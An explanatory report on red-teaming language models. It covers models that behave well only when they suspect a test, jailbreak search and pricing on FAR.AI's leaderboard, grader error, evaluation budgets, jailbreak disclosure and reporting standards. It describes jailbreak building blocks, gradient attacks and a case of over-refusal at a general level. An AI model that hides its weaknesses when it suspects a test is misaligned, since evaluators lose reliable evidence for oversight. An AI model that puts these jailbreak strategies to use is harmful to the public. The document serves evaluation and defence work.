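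Suppose a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, but suspects a test on 96% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only about 21 prompts then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few prompts, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 13% on the failure rate when the model suspects nothing, compared with 0.57% for the full set. Restoring the original bound would take about 13,000 prompts. If the model suspected a test every time, no number would be enough. The 96% came from a different kind of test, and the assumption that the model always behaves well when suspicious is a worst case, so the 13% is not an estimate for any real model.

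A positive control doesn't solve this problem if it is less suspicious than the model being tested. Suppose a campaign breaks the control 90% of the time, but a weak target would recognise half of the campaigns as tests and hide its weakness. The campaign would then break the weak target only 45% of the time. If it would break a robust model 10% of the time, a failed campaign should lower the chance that the target is weak from 50% to 38%, not to the 10% implied by the control's results. Running different tests may not help either. As Kaur points out, if a model adopts one cautious policy whenever it suspects a test, all of the tests measure that policy.

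The damage is probably smaller for ordinary jailbreaks. Real attackers send messages that look a lot like test prompts, so a model that refuses suspicious messages in a test may refuse them from attackers too, provided it is reacting to the attack itself. If it is reacting to something found only in tests, such as a famous benchmark prompt or an artificial file system, an attacker who avoids those clues will face a less cautious model. Tests of what agents do when left alone are more vulnerable, because an agent at work usually has no attacker's message to make it suspicious.

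Better results from newer models are also harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer ones behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may be better at noticing tests. More tests without failures can't settle the question, because both explanations predict them. Evaluators could make progress by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and repeating the test, as in the experiments that Hobbhahn describes, or by checking how often the model fails in real use, where there is no test to notice.

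## The attacker's cost as a measure of robustness

Skilled attackers with enough time have broken nearly every model they have tried, so with no limit on effort, the attack success rate would be close to 100% for almost every model. Models still differ in how much effort it takes to break them, and some evaluators therefore report that effort in hours, computation or dollars.

### The work factor

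The idea comes from cryptography, where specialists rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an adversary needs to break it. An attacker with unlimited time could break any cipher of this kind by trying every key. On average, this takes about 550 billion tries with a 40-bit key, which is feasible. A 128-bit key is worth using because it raises the average to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ tries, which is infeasible.

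*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for AI evaluation. In its example, two models are asked for a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. An attacker allowed ten attempts has a 100% success rate against both models, although the second took ten times as much effort. The expert hours that Davies uses to compare models are also a rough work factor.

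The analogy with ciphers is imperfect. Cryptographers know how many keys there are, but nobody can count the ways to phrase a request, so the known cost of breaking a model is only the cost of the cheapest attack anyone has found. An attacker who finds one key must also start again to find the next, whereas a universal jailbreak works for everyone who copies it. If a jailbreak costs $300 to find and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is 30 cents per user.

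### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the price of a universal jailbreak. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the team began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They consist of 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways of transforming the text, and six fixed follow-up messages. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

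The team wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous no matter why someone asks, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Two outside experts rated each technical question and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate uses overlap.

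To check that the models would normally refuse these goals, the team sent each goal ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Harmless base requests therefore probably didn't inflate the results much.

Running all 1,500 combinations on every goal and all four models would have taken 2.16 million runs. The team used three stages instead, judging each combination separately for each model and domain:

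| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

Stage 1 took 240,000 runs (1,500 × 40 × 4), a ninth of the full number, and only the combinations that passed went further. The screening probably lost few good attacks. If results on different goals are independent, a combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works 25% of the time has an 11% chance.

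A combination that passed all three stages in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak:

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200, if one exists |

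Expertise greatly reduces the number of combinations an attacker would need to try. Someone choosing at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing as well as the red-teamer would need one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini. The red-teamer had not tailored the choices to any particular model, so a specialist who did might do better.

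Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is wrong to suggest that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explains the pattern in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He says that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that dangerous questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones there. Grok's history fits this explanation. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

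These results cover models from July 2026, and FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them. Gray Swan has tested newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Converting that chance into a price requires knowing how an attacker would search for a successful attack.

### How strict the 75% threshold is

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the replies. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, for relevance to the goal, and for how much of a list of harmful details the reply contained. To count as a success, a reply had to score at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for harmful details.

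To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. They disagreed with it on 84, then relabelled those without seeing the earlier verdicts, which left 66 disagreements, or 89% agreement. The grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Relabelling only the disagreements could raise the agreement but never lower it, so the 89% is probably a little too high.

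If these error rates apply, the grader-error formula gives the true success rate of a jailbreak that only just reaches the threshold:

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.98

The jailbreak would actually work on about 98% of goals. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of goals would have an observed rate of about 69% and would usually miss the threshold. The threshold would then be much stricter than it looks, and FAR.AI would have missed many attacks that an ordinary criminal would consider reliable.

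But these error rates may not apply, because the measured miss rate depends on the balance of passes and fails among the replies, and for the two weaker models the team chose similar numbers of each. People agreed with 97% of the grader's passes for these models and judged that 28% of its fails were successes. If those proportions held for a jailbreak with an observed rate of 75%, its true rate would be 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.28, or about 80%. The same labels can therefore give an estimate of either 80% or 98%, depending on which proportions stay constant.

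The results for biology also suggest that the miss rate varies between attacks. The grader missed a third of the successful biology replies in the sample. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would average 67%, below the threshold. Yet ten combinations reached the threshold on Grok 4.3, perhaps because the best jailbreaks produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise.

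The sample did not include three of the four models on the leaderboard. The team had instead labelled replies from the older Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It found no successful attacks among the 200 Claude and GPT replies, so it couldn't measure how often the grader misses successes on those models. Even so, grading errors are unlikely to explain why 385 universal jailbreaks were found on one model and none on another.

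### From jailbreaks to dollars

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on the random search of each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A Gemini jailbreak cost almost five times as much mainly because the search found only 18, compared with 63 for Grok, and partly because testing Gemini cost more.

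An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

They assume that the attacker tries each combination on eight goals and drops it unless it works on at least four. The attacker then tests each remaining combination until it has had 103 attempts in all, enough for an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85%. If s is the share of combinations that pass the screening, the average number of attempts per combination is 8 + 95s.

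Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of combinations survive the screening, and one in 50 combinations is a universal jailbreak. On average, the attacker will try 50 combinations and make 17.5 attempts on each, for a total of about $44. Giving every combination the full 103 attempts would cost about $258. Careful screening therefore makes the attacker's search much cheaper, as it did for FAR.AI.

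The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another. This is debatable, because an attacker who picks at random from the same collection is as likely to pick one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. The factor makes more sense as a warning that other collections might not contain the idea the near-copies share.

With this formula, the cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four domains where they failed. The formula ranks the models in the same order as simple averages, but it can change the order of the domains. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the formula, at $206. The costs are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding which domain a company should fix first.

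For the models that never failed, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence, universal jailbreaks make up at most about 0.3% of all combinations. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one, and multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a minimum expected cost.

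This bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay far less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 10% chance of finding one among the first 35, for about a tenth of the expected cost. The published bound is $14,200 in all twelve cases where the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The figure is therefore safer to treat as a rough limit on what the test could detect than as a separate estimate for each model.

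### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI based a pass-fail standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, on the same attacks. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered example of these jailbreaks can reliably get a model to give usable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it. FAR.AI says that a model lacks state-of-the-art security if it fails, but may still be insecure if it passes.

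The claim about failing models is persuasive because two other companies' models withstood every attack in the test. Timm and colleagues add that companies have publicly described the necessary defences and already use them. These include separate filters on inputs and outputs, and programs that monitor a model's reasoning or internal activity for signs that it is about to give a harmful answer. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only models that meet the standard.

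A buyer who adopted the standard would also need to test for over-refusal, which Timm and colleagues do not report. Fable 5's safeguards correctly stopped all 360 harmful goals before the model had written anything. But Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. One anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens.

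### Measuring computation instead of money

Dollar costs depend on what companies charge. If a company halved its prices without changing its safeguards, its model would look half as hard to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid this by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. For each pass through a model:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so processing 300 tokens takes about 4.8 trillion operations. The researchers add up the operations over a whole attack, including any used by a second model to write the prompts. They then plot a "risk-compute curve", which compares the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds with the average computation spent per request. The curve shows the "compute to 50% risk", the computation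 an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

They tested ten small open-weight models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten steps per request. One attack picks from a set of ready-made templates. Another has a language model rewrite the prompt after each reply. The third, a gradient attack, uses the target's internal calculations to find text to add to the request, so it requires a copy of the weights.

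In one comparison, the researchers attacked Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a version with extra safety training. These are the results on 200 HarmBench requests, with computation in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Success rate, ordinary model | Success rate, safety-trained model | Compute to 50% risk, ordinary model | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained model |
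|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.86 | 0.83 | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Iterative rewriting | 0.98 | 0.75 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient attack | 0.36 | 0.67 | Never reached 50% | 189.0 |

The extra training made the model harder to break by rewriting but easier to break by the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas gradient attacks often produce strings unlike anything in the training data.

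An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could conclude that safety training had helped a lot, barely helped, or done harm, depending on the attack. An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest. Templates were the cheapest way to reach 50% on both models, and safety training raised their cost by only about 16%. The gradient attack remained the most expensive even after it became more effective, and anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards directly instead.

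Making a model larger had a similarly uneven effect. Among Qwen2.5 models, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for templates. Averaging the two would make the larger model look much safer against template attacks than it is.

Counting operations has its own drawbacks. Companies rarely publish how many parameters their closed models have, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation an attack on them would take. An attacker may also be short of time or expertise rather than computing power. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks designed around a particular defence, which they acknowledge would probably make the models look less robust.

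### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's prices cover the attempts but not the work of building the toolkit. An attacker starting from scratch would also have to collect and adapt the attacks, while one with a published jailbreak would pay almost nothing. Timm and colleagues accept that for attackers without their tools, the figures show relative difficulty, not an actual price.

Even the relative difficulty of attacking the models could depend on the toolkit. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their formula, but that didn't test whether it depends on the choice of attacks. Results from a different set of attacks are better evidence on that question. In F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, Fable 5 has a security score of 98.01, while Grok 4.5 has the lowest score on the leaderboard, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for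 Grok 4.3. F5 sells security products, but it had no obvious reason to reproduce FAR.AI's ranking.

Leaving out adaptive attacks is a more serious problem, because they are often the best way to break a well-defended model. Gleave says a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the expert's time cost $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, which is less than FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for random search. The $14,200 therefore can't be used as an estimate of what the cheapest successful attack would cost.

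FAR.AI replies that it wanted to set a minimum, and that searching for attacks separately on every model and goal would have been too expensive. This is a fair defence of the standard, since a model that fails against fixed combinations would hardly do better against an attacker who adapts. It is a weaker defence of the ranking, because Cisco found that the order of models could change when attackers could respond to their answers. The same might happen to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI's test can't distinguish.

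Any price also goes out of date. Better tools and cheaper models will reduce it even if a model's safeguards stay the same, and new filters may raise it. Ciphers have the same problem, and cryptographers respond by recommending longer keys. FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks regularly, and will then have to retest some old models to keep the prices comparable.

The estimates also leave out the risk of getting caught. Hundreds of failed attempts may attract attention, and a company can suspend the account or report its owner to the police. Suppose a company bans an account after 100 blocked messages and requires a $20 deposit for each new one. An attacker who screens 333 combinations with eight attempts each will send 2,664 messages. If the company blocks them all, the attacker will need 27 accounts and pay $540 in deposits. The deposits add little to the $14,200, but someone planning a bombing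 may worry much more about arrest than about money.

Gleave thinks bans are currently a weak deterrent because people can buy access through resellers. He favours a minimum deposit, which would make replacing accounts more expensive without requiring customers to prove who they are. FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out detection, so a company with good monitoring gets no credit for it. This would matter less for the ranking if every company monitored its users equally closely.

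A price also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, responded to the leaderboard by saying that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to grade those differences. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposed framework rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Gleave says that one developer has treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority while another said that fixing a similar one was not on its roadmap, so a shared scale would be useful.

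Shah's objection is reasonable, but it does not excuse the result. FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on at least three quarters of the goals in a domain such as chemical weapons or explosives, so the jailbreaks it counted already have wide scope. However, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and an expert might find that some would not work.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If Fable 5 refuses, they can try Grok 4.5, so raising the cost of breaking the strongest model protects the public only from harm that attackers couldn't do with a weaker one. Open-weight models may cost even less to break. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left them out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

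## What routine testing costs the evaluator

An evaluator has to pay for all the attempts that fail, while an attacker can stop once a jailbreak works. Evaluators also need people to check the grading, and they take on legal and psychological risks that are harder to estimate in money.

### A budget for 100,000 conversations

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 techniques on each of 500 harmful goals, ten times each. That makes 100,000 conversations per model, or 3 million for 30 models. Assume each conversation consists of one attack and one reply, each 1,000 tokens long.

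OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those prices, the 100,000 conversations cost $800 for input and $4,000 for output.

A cheap model can do the grading. In OpenAI's September price list, GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. At 2,500 input tokens (the goal, the reply and a rubric) and 200 output tokens per conversation, grading 100,000 conversations costs $35. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $2,800 for the same work.

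People then have to check the grader. Labelling 1,000 replies at three minutes each takes 50 hours. The nearest established profession is penetration testing, in which specialists break into computer systems with the owner's permission. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that these specialists earn an average of $53.09 an hour and that their companies charge $100 to $300 an hour. At $100 an hour, the check costs $5,000.

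| Item | One model | Thirty models |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | $4,800 | $144,000 |
| Automatic grading | $35 | $1,050 |
| Human check of 1,000 replies per model | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $9,835 | $295,050 |

The human check covers only 1% of the replies but costs more than all the conversations. The thirty-model total is somewhat high because many models are cheaper than Astra. If ten cost as much as Astra, ten as much as GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 and $10 per million tokens) and ten as much as Luna, the total falls to about $212,000. But a model that reasons at length could easily use 5,000 output tokens per reply, which at Astra's prices would raise the cost of its conversations from $4,800 to $20,800.

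Writing the goals also takes time and money, but evaluators only have to do it once. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, two outside experts rated each technical goal. At ten minutes per rating, rating 500 goals would take 167 hours and cost about $17,000. Timm and colleagues also used other AI models to rate drafts of the goals, and had to choose open-weight models because proprietary ones frequently refused.

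Several changes would make the test cheaper:

| Change | Cost per model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,835 | |
| Half-price batch processing | $7,435 | Replies take longer to arrive |
| Three attempts instead of ten | $6,451 | The test simulates a less persistent attacker |
| Screening the techniques first | $6,305 | The screen may drop a technique that works on only a few goals |
| Checking 200 replies instead of 1,000 | $5,835 | The grader's error rates are less certain |
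| Batch processing, screening and 200 checks | $1,657 | All of these except the reduced persistence |

Anthropic has offered the half-price rate on earlier models for requests that can wait. The screen in this example tries every technique twice on each of 50 goals, then uses the best five on all 500 goals with the full ten attempts, for a total of 27,000 conversations. FAR.AI screened its combinations in stages for the same reason.

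Checking fewer replies saves more than any other single change. If the grader is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 replies measures its accuracy to within about two percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within about four. Evaluators can also stop repeating a technique against a goal once it has worked. This saves about 35% of the conversations if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but only 4% if the chance is 1%, so it helps least with the most robust models.

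Long conversations cost far more to test. A model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so ten exchanges of the same length use 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At Astra's prices, that is $1.20 per conversation, 25 times the cost of a single exchange, and $120,000 for the full test of one model. Caching, a discount on text the model has already processed, would roughly halve this. An evaluator with a limited budget will be tempted to test only single messages, even though Cisco found that models can rank very differently in conversations.

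### People, crowds and programs

The $4,800 for automated conversations would instead buy 48 hours of a specialist's time, but programs are better at trying many variations. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses results from Crucible, a set of AI hacking challenges. Participants who used any automation succeeded at 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. However, only 3–5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled to begin with.

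*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites research finding that the most capable models now attack about as well as experienced human red-teamers. Exact comparisons are difficult. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract many beginners, so the average contestant's success rate understates what a skilled person can do. Programs also make far more attempts than people do, and each attempt costs much less, so a lower success rate per attempt doesn't necessarily make them worse value.

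An automated attacker can be a small model. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write attacks for any goal described in plain language. The training made it more effective even on kinds of goals it had not been trained on. But they measured success on those new goals with graders from Garak, which Erez and colleagues had found were often unreliable. Padmakumar and colleagues present the method as a complement to human testers.

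People are better than automated tools at noticing problems that nobody thought to test for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations at Microsoft. The company had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free program that generates attacks and scores replies. But in a video-processing application, the team found an outdated software component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Jailbreak prompts would not have revealed this fault because it was outside the model. The team also needed specialists to judge replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it found language models less reliable as graders.

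*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teaming by outside experts takes a lot of time and money, and recommends turning the findings into automated tests that cost less to repeat. After red-teamers caught GPT-4o unintentionally imitating a user's voice, OpenAI built a test for it. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from red-teamers, had GPT-4 write more like them, and used a classifier to check the results. OpenAI could then check later versions for the same kinds of problems without paying people to find them again.

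A crowdsourced contest costs about as much as a large automated test. Kahn reports $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn contest, which is close to the thirty-model budget above and doesn't include the cost of running the website or checking the winning attacks. The organisers get attackers with very different backgrounds, but they can't make the contestants spend equal effort on every model.

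### Results that go out of date

CSET describes red-teaming as capturing a model at one moment, so evaluators must repeat it to track changes. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic also revised Fable 5's biology safeguards after release to reduce false alarms, so a test result can become outdated even if the model's name doesn't change.

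Rerunning the full thirty-model test every two months would cost about $1.8 million a year. The cheapest version in the table, which covers only single messages, would cost about $300,000. Few university groups could pay even that.

### Access, account bans and legal risk

An outside tester may not know which model is answering. Anthropic redirects many Fable 5.2 queries about cybersecurity and biology to older Opus models, though API customers have to set up this redirection themselves. An evaluator who doesn't record which model wrote each reply could attribute an Opus model's refusal to Fable. Anthropic lets approved security teams and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards, but a test under those conditions is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would encounter.

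A developer could easily mistake 100,000 attack prompts from one account for a real attack and suspend the account, as happened during GAO's covert tests. If this happens halfway through the test, the evaluator gets incomplete results. The evaluator can avoid this by arranging an exemption in advance, but then the test leaves out a defence that real attackers face.

Testers may also be violating developers' usage policies, which prohibit trying to obtain harmful outputs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Many companies promise not to act against people who report security flaws in good faith. This protection, known as safe harbour, may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their ordinary security programmes.

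New state laws in the US may not give jailbreak testers legal protection any time soon. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI and finds that none includes a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, so they don't directly threaten researchers, and the review is more about people who use AI to test other systems than people who test AI.

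### Reporting a jailbreak

A tester who finds a dangerous jailbreak also has to work out whom to tell. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents. It is unclear whether a researcher could warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

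In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, since a record of the report could later help someone prove negligence.

They want developers to make four changes now:

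- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, and let researchers discuss their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year, on a wide range of harms.
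- Regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with other developers.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and relevant government body at once, and set a limited period of secrecy while the companies fixed the flaws. It would then help researchers publish their findings and would pay them from a fund supported by the developers. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process.

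Google objects that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about fixes, a warning would help other companies with the same weakness. However, the clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would benefit from better reporting channels.

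Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 suggests that much of the proposal is practical. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay submitters. The four immediate changes don't include an explicit promise to protect testers, so companies could adopt all four and still sue testers or close their accounts.

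### Dangerous replies and the people who read them

If 5% of the attacks in the example succeed, the evaluator will have 5,000 harmful replies from one model. Someone has to store them securely and decide who may read them. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers who apply for it. Withholding the details protects the public but makes the work harder to check for anyone without the full version.

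Evaluators also need rules about whom to warn first when they find a problem. The AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like serious security flaws and calls for advance notice to developers, but puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

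The people who write attacks and check replies can suffer too. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming differs from content moderation because the tester has to act as the abuser and help create the disturbing material. They cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, and feeling worse about themselves the better they were at the work. They also cite an experiment in which participants who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even when the character communicated only by text.

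It is not known how common such harm is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on it. Red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Pendse and colleagues base much of their argument on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators.

Some of the protections they suggest are cheap enough to adopt anyway. Testers could use a separate account or persona for attacks, switch between different kinds of project, and talk to colleagues afterwards about how the work affected them. Splitting the 50 hours of checking into four-hour sessions, each followed by a paid half-hour discussion, would add $625 per model, about 6% of the budget. Professional mental health care would cost more, and contractors often lack an employer who provides it.

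### Whether smaller groups can afford it

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that organisations with less money might be unable to do external red teaming at scale. If regulators required the full test for every release, large companies would hardly notice the cost, while a small developer might release fewer models or stop publishing them. Matching the test to the risk would avoid most of this:

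| Test | When to run it | What it includes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Every release or change to the safeguards | 2,000 conversations, 40 replies checked | $300 |
| Screened test | Every new model that strangers can use | 27,000 conversations, 200 replies checked | $2,300 |
| Deep test | Models with dangerous capabilities and agents with access to sensitive data | 100,000 conversations, 1,000 replies checked, three weeks of work by a specialist | $22,000 |

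These figures use the same prices as the main budget. A small developer that released one new model and eleven updates in a year would pay about $6,000 for the first two kinds of test.

The content of the tests should also vary, depending on how capable a model is and how people will use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may know too little about weapons to need testing on them. But even a weak model can do harm in some uses, and the same model is riskier when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write fiction.

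Sharing the work saves more. If 30 developers each commissioned expert ratings for their own 500 goals, they would spend about $500,000, whereas one evaluator could commission a single set for all of them for $17,000. Free tools such as PyRIT and Garak reduce the programming needed. Attacks are harder to share because some have to stay private, but an independent evaluator can run those on everyone's models. Academic groups could then spend their money on questions the shared test doesn't cover, though they would still need legal protection and reliable access to the models.

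Evaluators shouldn't use the cheap fixed set to decide which models get a deep test, because a model trained to pass it would escape closer examination. They could also choose one release in ten at random for a deep test, which would add about $2,200 to the average cost of testing a release.

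## How results should be reported

An evaluator who has paid for 100,000 conversations still has to describe them to people who will read only a page or two. Readers need nine pieces of information to interpret the result, and each one guards against a particular mistake:

| What to report | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A test that simulated casual users also covers a funded group |
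| Exact system (version, settings, system prompt, filters) | A company's chatbot will resist attacks as well as the filtered service in the test |
| Base requests, and how the evaluators chose them | A model that answered a harmless question has failed |
| Types of attack, including those left out | A model that resisted single messages will resist long conversations |
| Attempt budget | A 5% success rate means that persistent attackers will fail too |
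| Grader, with its error rates for each model | A lower success rate must come from a safer model |
| Counts, with intervals | No failures in 50 prompts is as reassuring as no failures in 5,000 |
| Over-refusal | A model that refuses everything is the best one to buy |
| Date | The model on sale today is the one in the test |

The choice of base requests can change a score severalfold. In its system card for GPT-5.2, an older model, OpenAI says it removed the jailbreak examples on which all of its models had been consistently safe, because the set was otherwise saturated. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 examples, a rate of 2%. If the developer drops 800 examples that none of its models fail on, the same 20 failures become 10% of the remaining 200. Both rates are correct, but someone who compared the 10% with another company's unfiltered 2% would think the first model was five times worse.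 OpenAI disclosed the filtering, so its readers can avoid this mistake. It also attributed some of one model's errors to "grader issues", and readers could correct the score if they knew how many.

The date matters because developers change both their models and their published results. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected some of its health scores on September 22 after finding a misconfigured test. OpenAI also warns in the card that its scores for older models may differ from those it published at launch, because they may come from later versions of those models.

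### Recommendations from two papers

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for tests whose success rates people will compare. Evaluators should define what they are measuring, for instance with a threat model. They should choose estimands that make sense to compare. They should check that complying with each base request would count as a failure under their own definition. They should also report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and, where appropriate, each jailbreak, and correct the rates if the errors differ much.

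Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that nobody can fix most of these problems afterwards unless the evaluators logged the test in great detail. A reader who prefers a different attempt budget or grader can recalculate the rate from a record of every attempt, but not from the final percentage alone.

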